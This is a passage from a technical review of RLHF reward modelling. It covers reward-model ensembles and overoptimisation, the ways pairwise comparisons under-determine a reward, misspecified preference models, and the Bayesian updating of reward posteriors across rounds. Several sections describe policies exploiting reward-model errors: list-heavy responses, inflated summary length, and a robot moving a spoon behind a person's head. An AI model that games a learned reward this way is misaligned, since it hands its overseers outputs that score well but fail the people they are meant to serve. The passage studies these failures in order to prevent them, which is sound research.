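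Pretraining diversity also improved the results. A larger T5 reward model preferred the best-of-64 summary to one from the starting policy 85.3% of the time when a single reward model chose it, 87.3% when the fine-tuning ensemble did, and 90.0% when the pretraining ensemble did. The gains were larger under reinforcement learning, but scores still fell when the KL penalty was weakened. On the summarisation task with 220-million-parameter reward models, reducing the penalty from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered the larger model's score from −0.40 to −1.78 for policies trained on a single reward model, from −0.39 to −1.31 for the fine-tuning ensemble, and from −0.37 to −0.82 for the pretraining ensemble. The larger model had trained on the same preference data and may have shared some of the errors. Eisenstein and colleagues found more overoptimisation when the judge was PaLM 2, a language model that had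 not seen those data.

Some errors persisted even with the pretraining ensemble. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses contained a list. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, roughly 50% of the policy's responses did, and three of the five members produced the same effect on their own. In summarisation, the ensemble's policy doubled the length of its summaries and the amount of text it copied from the source. When the reward was for factual consistency, every member drove the policy towards short summaries with fewer numbers. Subtracting the standard deviation of the members' rewards from their mean cannot prevent these errors, because the members' rewards differ little.

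Eisenstein and colleagues connect these failures with earlier findings that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the decision boundary but underestimate it far from the training data, where members tend to extrapolate in the same way. They expect the same problem with Monte Carlo dropout and other methods whose uncertainty estimates do not grow with distance from the data. Policy training worsens the problem because it favors responses that all members score highly.

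Other tests broadly agree, though none repeats this experiment with fresh pretraining runs. Ahmed and colleagues cite Gleave and Irving (2022), who found that linear heads on a shared network improved calibration but that the heads' uncertainty was only weakly related to their actual errors. Ahmed and colleagues suspect that the summarisation tasks in that study were to blame, and their own three heads did help against overoptimisation. But the three separate models in their comparison also came from one pretrained network, so the similar results from the two set-ups are no evidence of what different pretraining would add. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles worked better against reward hacking than linear heads did, which fits the idea that diversity deeper in the network helps more.

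The test on mathematical, legal and foreign-language data is more relevant. Sun and colleagues trained five reward models separately from one pretrained 8-billion-parameter Llama model and used the spread of their scores as an uncertainty estimate. The spread was about the same on the five unfamiliar datasets as on ordinary chat, and it barely changed between English conversation and Japanese.

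## What comparisons cannot determine about a reward

Even unlimited labelling leaves some ambiguity about the reward, and part of it never affects a policy. Harmful ambiguity arises when the compared responses never varied some feature independently of the others, or when people do not choose as the preference model assumes.

### Terms that depend only on the prompt

Let $r'(x,y)=r(x,y)+c(x)$, where $c$ is any function of the prompt. Bradley-Terry probabilities depend only on differences between rewards, so $c(x)$ cancels from them. It also cancels from the optimal KL-penalised policy:

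$$
\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y)+c(x))/\tau}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y')+c(x))/\tau}}
=\frac{e^{c(x)/\tau}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau}}{e^{c(x)/\tau}\,Z(x)}=\pi^*(y\mid x).
$$

A bonus that goes to every response to a prompt does not favour any of them, and a policy cannot choose its prompts.

If people compare every pair of responses to each prompt, without limit, nothing else stays open. Suppose $r$ and $r'$ predict the same probability for every pair. The logistic function is strictly increasing, so the two rewards have the same differences, and for any fixed response $y_0$

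$$
r'(x,y)-r(x,y)=r'(x,y_0)-r(x,y_0),
$$

which depends only on $x$. The same is true of the policy. Two rewards with the same optimal policy, at the same $\tau$ and with a reference policy that gives every response some probability, can differ only by $\tau\log[Z'(x)/Z(x)]$. A complete set of comparisons therefore contains exactly the information about the reward that the KL-penalised policy requires.

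Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general test for this kind of match. Let $f(R)$ be the data that a reward function $R$ would produce in unlimited quantity, and $g(R)$ whatever one wants to compute from the reward. The data are sufficient if

$$
f(R_1)=f(R_2)\;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1)=g(R_2)\quad\text{for all } R_1,R_2 .
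$$

The ambiguity of a data source is what its data leave undetermined about the reward, and an application's ambiguity tolerance is the ambiguity it can accept. Applications differ in their tolerance, so the same data can be sufficient for one and not for another.

| Computed from the reward | Changes to the reward that make no difference |
|---|---|
| The best of N sampled responses | Any change that keeps the ranking of responses to each prompt |
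| Bradley-Terry probabilities for all pairs | Adding a function of the prompt |
| The optimal policy under a KL penalty of fixed strength | Adding a function of the prompt |
| Raw scores, for instance to compare answers to different prompts | None |

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, so an ordinary classifier can replace the Bradley-Terry model. A correct ranking is enough for picking the best of N responses, but not for KL-penalised training, where doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\tau$. They also recommend comparing responses to different prompts. Such a comparison depends on $c(x)-c(x')$, so enough of them would determine $c$ up to a single constant. Raw scores would then be comparable across prompts, but the optimal policy would stay the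 same.

Skalse and colleagues study tasks with rewards at every step, where more kinds of changes to the reward are harmless. The best known is potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. It adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\Phi$ is any function of the state that is zero at the end of the task. Over a whole episode, the added terms cancel in sequence and leave only $-\Phi(s_0)$. If each token of a response counts as a step, $s_0$ is the prompt, so potential shaping adds a function of the prompt to the total reward.

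### Tasks with several steps

Adding a constant to the reward does not change which policy is best if every policy collects the constant exactly once. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) examine tasks where this is not the case. In their setting, people compare short segments of behaviour, and the usual preference model, partial return, applies the Bradley-Terry formula to each segment's total reward. Knox and colleagues prove that even infinitely many such comparisons can fail to identify the best policy.

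Comparisons between segments of equal length cannot determine a constant added to every step's reward, which matters when a task can end early. Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches its goal. Adding 2 to each step's reward makes it +1. If both segments in a comparison have five steps, both sums rise by 10 and the preference probability stays the same. But the optimal policy changes from taking the shortest route to the goal to avoiding the goal for as long as possible. Comparing segments of different lengths would reveal the constant.

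Labels without noise cause a different problem, because they show which outcome is better but not by how much. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with even odds of losing 10 points or winning a prize. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 points, for an average of 0.5, but not if it is 9, for an average of −0.5. If labels always favour the higher reward, they are identical in both cases, since the prize is preferred to the safe outcome and the safe outcome to the loss. With Bradley-Terry noise, the size of the difference can be estimated, but only from how often the safe outcome is preferred to the prize, which is about once in 60,000 comparisons if the prize is worth 11 points and once in 8,100 if it is worth 9.

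When a gold reward model labels pairs of language-model responses by always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred, as in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the labels determine only a ranking. A ranking is enough to pick the best of N responses, but a KL-penalised policy also depends on the size of the score differences. If a reward model trained on these labels can rank every training pair correctly, scaling up its scores always improves the fit, so the scale depends on regularisation or on when training stops.

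The third problem is that comparisons of single steps contain no information about the discount factor $\gamma$, and most language-model fine-tuning treats a whole response as one step. The discount factor can matter in a conversation, though not for a policy that only ever writes one response. Suppose an immediate answer has a reward of 3 and ends the exchange, while a clarifying question has a reward of 1 and leads to an answer with a reward of 4. The question is the better choice if $1+4\gamma>3$, but single-response comparisons cannot determine whether $\gamma$ is above 0.5.

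Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge a segment by its regret, meaning how far its actions fall short of the best available ones. Only optimal segments have zero regret, so the top-ranked segments show which actions are optimal. They prove that unlimited regret-based comparisons always identify the set of optimal policies, provided people can recognise optimal behaviour and compare every possible pair of segments. For two complete responses to the same prompt, the two models predict the same preferences, because the best achievable reward is the same for both responses and cancels when their regrets are subtracted. The choice of model matters for conversations, partial responses and agents that act over many steps.

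### Comparison graphs and missing coverage

In its original use, the Bradley-Terry model gives every competitor a separate score. The matches form a graph with a point for each competitor and a line between any two that have met. If the graph falls into separate parts, adding a constant to all the scores in one part doesn't change the predictions for any match that was played, so scores in different parts are not comparable. If the graph is connected, unlimited matches between the linked competitors determine all the scores, up to a constant added to every score. With finite data, a connected graph may not be enough, because the best-fitting score for a competitor that has won every match is infinite.

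Chatbot leaderboards easily meet these conditions. Sun, Shen and Ton cite one with 130 models and 1.7 million comparisons, more than 26,000 for each model. In theory, estimating $N$ scores from random pairings takes at least on the order of $N\log N$ comparisons. A preference dataset typically has only $N/2$ comparisons for $N$ responses, because each response appears once. Its comparison graph consists of isolated pairs, and a response from a new policy is not in the graph.

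Shared features make learning possible in spite of this. If $r_\theta(x,y)=\theta^\top\phi(x,y)$, comparisons of quite different responses all bear on the same weights. What matters is then whether the comparisons cover the features. Suppose there is a direction $v$ in which the compared responses never differ, so that $\Delta\phi_i^\top v=0$ for every comparison. The weights $\theta$ and $\theta+kv$ predict the same labels for any number $k$, and the Hessian of the log posterior satisfies

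$$
Hv=\lambda v+\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\Delta\phi_i\,(\Delta\phi_i^\top v)=\lambda v .
$$

The variance along $v$ therefore stays at its prior value $1/\lambda$, no matter how many comparisons are collected. In the facts-and-length example, $v$ is $(1,-1)$. Four comparisons between a response with one more fact and a response with 100 more words, with each kind of response winning twice, would reduce the standard deviation of the difference between the weights from 2.8 to 0.9.

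Two compared responses share the same prompt, so comparisons cannot determine how the reward depends on the prompt's topic. This does no harm because no response can change the topic. Missing coverage is harmful because a policy can vary features that never differed between the compared responses.

Coverage can also be poor without being absent. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, measure it by what they call the connectivity degree:

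$$
\lambda_{\mathrm{conn}}=\inf_{f,g}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\tilde P}\big[(\Delta f-\Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}_Q(f-g)} .
$$

Here $f$ and $g$ are two candidate reward functions, $\tilde P$ is the distribution of compared pairs, and $Q$ is the distribution of responses on which the reward has to be right. The numerator measures how differently the two candidates judge the pairs in the data. The denominator is the variance of their disagreement across responses to the same prompt. The ratio approaches zero if two candidates agree on the data but disagree on responses from $Q$.

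When each response has its own score, the connectivity degree corresponds to the Fiedler value of the comparison graph, which is zero exactly when the graph is disconnected. When rewards are linear, the degree is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix of feature differences. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the squared error in reward differences under $Q$ is at most a constant times $1/\lambda_{\mathrm{conn}}$ times a term that shrinks as data accumulate.

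For example, suppose the number of facts and the length vary independently under $Q$, each with variance 1. If half the comparisons have the feature difference $(1,1)$ and half have $(1,-1)$, the connectivity degree is 1. If only one comparison in a hundred has $(1,-1)$, the degree falls to 0.02, and the bound on the error is fifty times larger. The error on a test set with the same composition would barely reflect the problem, because only one test pair in a hundred depends on the poorly covered direction.

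Pukdee and colleagues also computed the measure on real data. For each of four datasets, they trained a linear reward head on 10,000 comparisons, using frozen embeddings from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They then tested all four heads on UltraFeedback prompts and responses labeled by a stronger reward model. The margin in the table is the typical size of the learned reward differences.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity degree (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
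|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The two datasets with the lowest connectivity consist largely of safety comparisons and produced the lowest accuracy on general instructions. SHP has better coverage and produced higher accuracy despite its smaller margins. But these are only four datasets, and PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF with about a quarter of the connectivity. In experiments on synthetic data, low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. This is expected of a worst-case measure, since the true reward may not lie in the poorly covered direction.

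Neural networks have no fixed set of weights to identify, and the guarantees for them are weaker. Sun, Shen and Ton prove that a network trained on fixed embeddings learns the correct preference probabilities as the data grows, if the true reward is a smooth enough function of those embeddings. Apart from logarithmic factors, their error bound shrinks as $n^{-k/(k+d)}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons, $k$ depends on the smoothness and $d$ is the dimension of the embedding. With $k=4$ and $d=4{,}096$, a thousand times more data lowers this factor by less than 1%. The bound is also on the average error over pairs like those in the data, so it doesn't guarantee accuracy on other responses.

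### Low error and poor policies

A short calculation shows how far a low average error can protect a policy. Let $D$ be the distribution of responses in the data and $\varepsilon=\mathbb{E}_D|\hat r-r|$ the average error of the learned reward. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that maximises $\hat r$ and $\pi^*$ the one that maximises the true reward $r$. Since $\hat\pi$ has at least as high a learned reward as $\pi^*$,

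$$
\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}|r-\hat r|+\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}|r-\hat r|\;\le\;2C\varepsilon,
$$

where $C$ is the largest factor by which either policy raises the probability of a response above its probability in the data. The left side is the regret of the trained policy. For any one data distribution that covers every response, a small enough error does ensure low regret. But "small enough" depends on $C$, which is enormous for text.

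Suppose one response in a thousand belongs to a type that the reward model overrates by 10 points, and the model scores everything else correctly. The average error is 0.01 points. About 0.2% of comparisons include such a response, so accuracy falls by at most 0.2 percentage points. If the extra 10 points put these responses at the top of the ranking, the policy that maximises $\hat r$ produces only these responses and can lose up to 10 points of true reward.

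In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) produced this failure in simulated robots, using reward networks with only two hidden layers. They labelled the comparisons with a programmed reward function, so they knew the true reward. They generated behaviour by mixing random actions into an expert policy, trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons, and then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

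| Task | Test accuracy of the learned reward | Learned reward of the two policies (trained on learned / true reward) | Success rate of the two policies (trained on learned / true reward) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target with an arm | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 277 / 124 | 60% / 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | 1% / 97% |

In all three tasks the learned reward ranked the worse policy above the better one, so the failures came from the reward and not the reinforcement learning. The feeding robot clearly shows the effect of missing coverage. In most of the training data the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the signed distance to the mouth predicted nearly as well as the absolute distance. The reward model relied on the signed distance, which keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, and the trained robot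 moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

More comparisons of the same kind helped some tasks much more than others. Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 6% to 60% in feeding, but only from 4% to 10% in reaching and from 0% to 1% in scratching. In a fourth task, running, the learned reward was roughly right from 7,140 comparisons onwards. The true reward in running depends mainly on forward speed, which was one of the reward model's inputs.

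Missing inputs did more harm than missing data. When Tien and colleagues hid information about the food from the feeding reward model, the success rate fell from 97% to 4%, and the robot brought the spoon to the mouth after spilling the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without that information, so only the reward model needed it.

Label noise also made the rewards worse, even though in theory it reveals the size of reward differences. Tien and colleagues measured the distance between learned and true rewards in the feeding task with a metric that ignores potential shaping and changes of scale. A test on the training behaviour would have ranked the reward learned from noisy labels above the one learned from noiseless labels, because it was slightly closer to the true reward there (0.136 against 0.165). But it was further from the true reward on the behaviour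 that the robots reached during reinforcement learning (0.164 against 0.130).

Tien and colleagues also tried a form of iterated fine-tuning for 50 rounds. In each round they took ten new trajectories from the latest policy, labelled them against each other and against the old ones, and continued training the reward model and the policy. The reward model's test error stayed very low, but the policy still performed poorly. In the facts-and-length example, one label on a new kind of response was almost decisive because only two candidate rewards were left. A network, however, can fit the new labels in many ways and still be wrong about whatever the policy does next. The experiment was preliminary and leaves open whether more trajectories per round would have worked, but it does show that fresh labels on the current policy's behaviour are not always enough.

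### When the preference model is wrong

So far people have chosen as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. Pukdee and colleagues drop that assumption and start from the actual probability $\omega(y\succ y'\mid x)$ that people prefer $y$ to $y'$. They prove that a Bradley-Terry reward can reproduce these probabilities exactly when there is a positive function $h$ such that, for every compared pair,

$$
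\frac{\omega(y\succ y'\mid x)}{\omega(y'\succ y\mid x)}=\frac{h(x,y)}{h(x,y')} .
$$

The reward is then $\log h$. For three responses A, B and C, the condition requires the odds of A over C to equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C.

One way to satisfy it is to draw preferred and rejected responses independently from two separate sources, with probabilities $p_+(y\mid x)$ and $p_-(y\mid x)$. The reward that fits such data is

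$$
r(x,y)=\log\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)} .
$$

Bou and colleagues' data have this form if their two policies sampled independently, since the expert wrote every preferred response and the baseline wrote every rejected one. With unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, the learned reward would be the log ratio of the two policies' probabilities. If the expert were the exact optimum of KL-penalised training from the baseline, this log ratio would equal the expert's training reward divided by $\tau$, plus a function of the prompt. Otherwise it would also reflect any other habit that distinguishes the expert from the baseline. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the two responses may not be independent when someone makes the preferred one by editing the rejected one.

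Under a Bradley-Terry model, the odds that A beats C equal the odds that A beats B times the odds that B beats C. Groups of people with different preferences easily violate this condition. Suppose half the annotators find A three points better than B and B three points better than C, while the other half are indifferent. Then A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.73 each, and A beats C with probability 0.75. Multiplying the odds would give 0.88 for A over C, so no Bradley-Terry reward fits all three probabilities.

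Pukdee and colleagues prove that in such cases the fit converges to the Bradley-Terry model with the smallest average KL divergence from the true probabilities, weighting each pair by how often it occurs in the data. The result therefore depends on which pairs people compared. In the example, with equal steps from C to B and from B to A, the fitted value of a step is 0.98 if the data contain only neighbouring pairs, 0.55 if they contain only A against C, and 0.71 if all three pairs are equally common. The average value of a step across annotators is 1.5. More labels would make each of these estimates more precise but would not bring them closer together, and a posterior would narrow around the one that corresponds to the mix of pairs in the data.

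The ranking can also be wrong. If 70% of people find A one point better than B and 30% find B ten points better than A, then A wins 51% of comparisons and gets a slightly higher fitted reward. Yet B is 2.3 points better on average.

Pukdee and colleagues checked the convergence result with synthetic data. They altered a set of Bradley-Terry preferences so that no reward could reproduce them, without changing the best approximation. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the learned reward's distance from that approximation fell from 0.24 to 0.10 with the original preferences and from 0.25 to 0.07 with the altered ones. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 0.069 to 0.028 with the original preferences, but only from 0.102 to 0.066 with the altered ones. Part of the remaining error with the altered preferences arises because the Bradley-Terry model cannot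 fit them, and more comparisons would not remove it.

The assumption about what people judge when they compare clips can also be wrong. Knox and colleagues describe two clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car speeds towards the wall but has not yet hit it. In the second, it avoids a crash but scrapes the wall. Only the scrape incurs a penalty, so the partial-return model predicts that people will prefer the first clip. Knox and colleagues expect most people to prefer the second, as the regret model predicts. If they do, a reward fitted to their labels under the partial-return model would have to value scraping the wall above driving towards it. That reward would describe the quality of the driver's decisions rather than the rewards in the clips.

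### Means, variances and anchors

Labels on a single pair cannot separate the means of a mean-variance head from its variances, and in some versions even comparisons of every pair leave the overall scale open. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, consider rewards that vary from one judgement to the next, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. Annotators prefer whichever response has the higher reward on that occasion, so

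$$
P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right),
$$

where $\Phi$ is now the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the first mean is one point higher and the standard deviations are 0.6 and 0.8, the probability is 0.84. If the lead is two points and the standard deviations are 1.2 and 1.6, it is 0.84 again. Multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same number changes no probability on any pair, so no quantity of comparisons can reveal the scale. Bradley-Terry rewards do not have this problem because the width of the logistic noise is fixed in advance.

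Fang and colleagues remove the ambiguity with labels on single responses. Each label records whether a response's reward exceeds a low threshold $a_1$ and whether it exceeds a high threshold $a_2$. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the probabilities of these events, and $z_k=\Phi^{-1}(q_k)$, then $\mu-a_1=s z_1$ and $\mu-a_2=s z_2$. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$
s=\frac{a_2-a_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad \mu=a_1+s z_1 .
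$$

With thresholds at 0 and 2, suppose a response exceeds the lower one 84% of the time and the upper one 16% of the time. Then $z_1=1$ and $z_2=-1$, so the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1. If those rates are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2. A single threshold would give only one equation for both the mean and the standard deviation.

Fang and colleagues took the anchor labels from an existing reward model or from language models acting as judges. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on four datasets in which annotators had disagreed. When trained on HelpSteer3, a Bradley-Terry model reached 79.4% accuracy on RewardBench, a Gaussian model without anchors reached 78.7%, and versions with anchors reached between 79.9% and 83.8%. The results were less uniform on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences. When trained on MultiPref, the model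 with anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored higher than Bradley-Terry on RewardBench (80.4% against 71.7%) but lower on PPE-P (58.2% against 59.3%).

These gains may not have come from identifying the variance. The anchor labels contain a strong outside model's judgement of quality, which none of the competing reward models had. A Bradley-Terry model trained with the same extra labels would have been a fairer comparison. The ambiguity of scale is also mild in itself, since multiplying all rewards by a constant has the same effect on the KL-penalised policy as changing $\tau$.

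The experiments also used different labels from the proof. The proof uses the probability that a varying human judgement exceeds each threshold, whereas the experiments used one score per response and recorded which thresholds it exceeded, so the observed frequencies for a single response are always 0 or 1. The network can still learn a variance by pooling similar responses, but the anchors then measure how much the outside judge's scores vary among those responses, which may differ from how much people disagree about any one of them.

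## How a posterior is carried from one round to the next

When new comparisons arrive, a developer can update the reward model in three ways. Sequential updating uses the posterior from the earlier batches as the prior for the new one, so the developer no longer needs the old comparisons. *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* (2025), a survey of methods that learn from a stream of data, describes this reuse as what makes Bayesian inference a natural fit for learning over time. A pooled refit starts again from the original prior and fits the model to every comparison collected so far. Incremental adjustment starts from the current weights and takes gradient steps on the new batch alone, without storing any measure of uncertainty.

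The citation example shows how the three differ. The citing response won three of the first four comparisons. Suppose it wins only three of the next twelve.

| Procedure | Estimated value of a citation | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new batch | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Sequential updating with a stored Gaussian | −0.52 | 0.51 |
| Pooled refit on all 16 comparisons | −0.48 | 0.50 |
| Gradient steps on the 12 new comparisons until they converge | −1.10 | none |

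Incremental adjustment ends at the value that best fits the new batch, regardless of the first four labels. If the developer stops it early, the estimate falls between 0.84 and −1.10, but where it falls depends on the learning rate and the number of steps, not on how much evidence each batch contains. The other two procedures give nearly the same result, differing slightly because the posterior after four comparisons is only approximately Gaussian.

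### Exact inference in one step or several

With exact posteriors that gap would vanish. Let $\mathcal D_1$ and $\mathcal D_2$ be two batches of comparisons. Bayes' rule gives

$$
p(\theta\mid\mathcal D_1,\mathcal D_2)\;\propto\;\underbrace{p(\theta)\,p(\mathcal D_1\mid\theta)}_{\propto\; p(\theta\mid\mathcal D_1)}\;p(\mathcal D_2\mid\theta).
$$

Multiplying all the factors on the right side together gives the pooled posterior, and multiplying them one at a time from left to right is sequential updating. Because the order of multiplication doesn't matter, the posterior is the same however the data are split and in whatever order the parts are used.

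The argument needs the assumption that, once $\theta$ is known, the first batch contains no further information about the labels in the second. *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning* (Kessler, Cobb and colleagues, 2023) states this assumption explicitly. Iterated fine-tuning does not violate it. The policy that generates the second batch depends on the labels in the first, but given those labels it does not depend on $\theta$, so the probability that it generates a particular pair is constant in $\theta$ and cancels. The assumption fails if the labellers' preferences change between rounds, because then no single $\theta$ describes both batches.

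Dividing the same comparisons into several rounds does not itself change the exact posterior. If five rounds of updating give a different result from one, with the same comparisons, model and prior, the difference must come from the approximation or the optimiser.

### Why a stored Gaussian cannot widen

In practice the stored posterior is nearly always a Gaussian. Let its mean after round $k-1$ be $m_{k-1}$ and its precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance, be $H_{k-1}=\Sigma_{k-1}^{-1}$. With a linear reward and Bradley-Terry labels, the negative log posterior after the next batch is, up to a constant,

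$$
J(\theta)=\tfrac12(\theta-m_{k-1})^\top H_{k-1}(\theta-m_{k-1})-\sum_{i\in\mathcal D_k}\log\sigma(\theta^\top\Delta\phi_i).
$$

The quadratic term pulls the weights towards their old values, most strongly in the directions where the old posterior is narrow. Since $\log\sigma(u)$ has first derivative $1-\sigma(u)$ and second derivative $-\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$,

$$
\nabla J=H_{k-1}(\theta-m_{k-1})-\sum_{i\in\mathcal D_k}(1-p_i)\,\Delta\phi_i,\qquad
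\nabla^2J=H_{k-1}+\sum_{i\in\mathcal D_k}p_i(1-p_i)\,\Delta\phi_i\Delta\phi_i^\top .
$$

The new mean $m_k$ is the point where the gradient is zero, and the Laplace approximation takes the second derivative at that point as the new precision:

$$
H_k=H_{k-1}+\sum_{i\in\mathcal D_k}p_i(1-p_i)\,\Delta\phi_i\Delta\phi_i^\top .
$$

For any direction $v$ in the space of weights,

$$
v^\top H_k v=v^\top H_{k-1}v+\sum_{i\in\mathcal D_k}p_i(1-p_i)\,(v^\top\Delta\phi_i)^2\;\ge\;v^\top H_{k-1}v .
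$$

No term in the sum can be negative, so the precision cannot fall in any direction. The variance of every reward difference and the determinant of the covariance matrix therefore stay the same or shrink. As with a single parameter, the labels affect the precision only by moving the peak, because reversing a label changes the sign of $\Delta\phi_i$ but not the outer product $\Delta\phi_i\Delta\phi_i^\top$.

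In the citation example, the twelve comparisons that contradicted the first four reduced the standard deviation from 0.96 to 0.51, slightly below the 0.54 that nine wins in twelve would have given.

Random labels have the same effect on a larger scale. The factor $p(1-p)$ is greatest at $p=0.5$, where it is 0.25, and falls to about 0.05 at $p=0.95$. If labellers choose by coin toss, and there are many more comparisons than weights, the fitted weights stay near zero and every $p_i$ stays near 0.5. Each comparison then adds close to the maximum precision. After 100 comparisons that split evenly, the value of a citation has a standard deviation of 0.20. If the citing response wins 95 of the 100, the standard deviation is 0.42. This is correct in a sense, because an even split is good evidence that the value is close to zero, while a near-unanimous vote shows that it is large but not how large.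 However, the speed of contraction therefore does not measure how much the labellers' choices reveal about what they want.

### The same result for variational inference

Bou and colleagues update a mean-field Gaussian, which has a separate variance $s_j^2$ for each weight and no covariances. Variational inference chooses these variances by maximising the ELBO instead of reading them off the curvature, but the conclusion is the same. The parts of the ELBO that depend on $s_j^2$ are

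$$
\mathbb E_q\Big[\sum_{i\in\mathcal D_k}\log\sigma(\theta^\top\Delta\phi_i)\Big]+\tfrac12\log s_j^2-\frac{s_j^2}{2\,s_{j,\mathrm{old}}^2},
$$

where $s_{j,\mathrm{old}}^2$ is the variance from the previous round. When $\theta$ has a Gaussian distribution, the derivative of an average $\mathbb E_q[f(\theta)]$ with respect to $s_j^2$ is half the average of $\partial^2f/\partial\theta_j^2$. Setting the derivative of the whole expression to zero gives

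$$
\frac{1}{s_j^2}=\frac{1}{s_{j,\mathrm{old}}^2}+\sum_{i\in\mathcal D_k}\mathbb E_q\big[p_i(1-p_i)\big]\,\Delta\phi_{ij}^2 .
$$

This update differs from the Laplace update only in that it averages $p_i(1-p_i)$ over the posterior. The likelihood that Bou and colleagues use also multiplies reward differences by a fixed temperature $\alpha$, which multiplies the sum by $\alpha^2$ and does not affect its sign. Therefore, at the optimum of each round, no variance is larger than it was before.

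Bou and colleagues use the log-determinant as their main audit measure. They take a steady fall across rounds as concrete evidence that the reward is becoming less ambiguous, and any rise as a warning of conflicting data or a misspecified reward. Neither inference holds for a fully optimised posterior. The algebra makes the log-determinant fall for any labels, so the fall they measured would occur whether or not the data identify the reward. A rise is impossible under full optimisation, so one would more likely mean that the optimiser had stopped early or that its gradient estimates were noisy.

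### When a pooled refit widens

A pooled refit can lower the total precision because it re-evaluates every $p_i$, including those of the old comparisons. If the new batch moves the peak to a point where the old labels are more predictable, the old comparisons contribute less precision, and this reduction can exceed what the new comparisons add.

Suppose the prior standard deviation is again 2. In the first ten comparisons, the responses differ by three citations, and the one with more citations wins six times, so a citation seems to be worth little. In the next twenty comparisons, the responses differ by one citation, and the one with more wins every time.

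| | Estimated value of a citation | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| After 10 comparisons | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Sequential updating with a stored Gaussian | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| Pooled refit on all 30 | 0.55 | 0.24 |

At the new peak, the model gives the response with three more citations an 84% chance of winning, up from 60% at the old peak. The precision from the first ten comparisons falls from 21.6 to 12.1, and the twenty new ones add only 4.6. Sequential updating doesn't account for this drop because the stored Gaussian keeps the curvature that the old data had at the old peak.

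The pooled refit is closer here to the exact posterior, which has a standard deviation of 0.23 after ten comparisons and 0.25 after thirty when computed by numerical integration. An exact posterior can therefore widen when new labels are surprising. However, if one draws labels from the model's own predictions, the expected variance after the update is never greater than the variance before. A method whose uncertainty can only fall hides the cases in which new evidence should make a developer less confident.

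### What a diagonal Gaussian loses between rounds

A mean-field posterior also discards correlations between weights. Within one round, this misstates some uncertainties. Across rounds the misstatement becomes the next prior.

Take the weights for facts and length again, now with a prior variance of 1 each. In every comparison the fuller response has one more fact and 100 more words, so the data bear only on the sum of the weights. Suppose the factors $p_i(1-p_i)$ add up to 100, which takes about 400 comparisons if the votes are close to even. The exact precision matrix in the Gaussian approximation, and its inverse, are

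$$
H=\begin{pmatrix}101&100\\100&101\end{pmatrix},\qquad
\Sigma=\frac{1}{201}\begin{pmatrix}101&-100\\-100&101\end{pmatrix}.
$$

The closest mean-field Gaussian keeps the diagonal of $H$ and sets the rest to zero, so that each weight has a variance of $1/101$.

| | Full Gaussian | Mean-field Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of each weight | 0.50 | 0.0099 |
| Variance of the sum | 0.010 | 0.020 |
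| Variance of the difference | 2.00 | 0.020 |
| Log-determinant of the covariance | −5.3 | −9.2 |

The full Gaussian correctly leaves the variance of the difference at its prior value of 2. The mean-field Gaussian makes this variance a hundred times smaller and again has the lower log-determinant.

When the 400 comparisons are divided into five rounds of 80, the log-determinant of the full Gaussian falls from 0 to −3.7, −4.4, −4.8, −5.1 and −5.3 after successive rounds. The mean-field Gaussian's falls to −6.1, −7.4, −8.2, −8.8 and −9.2. Both fall in every round, even though no round provides information about the difference between the weights, because the log-determinant adds up the gains in certainty in all directions.

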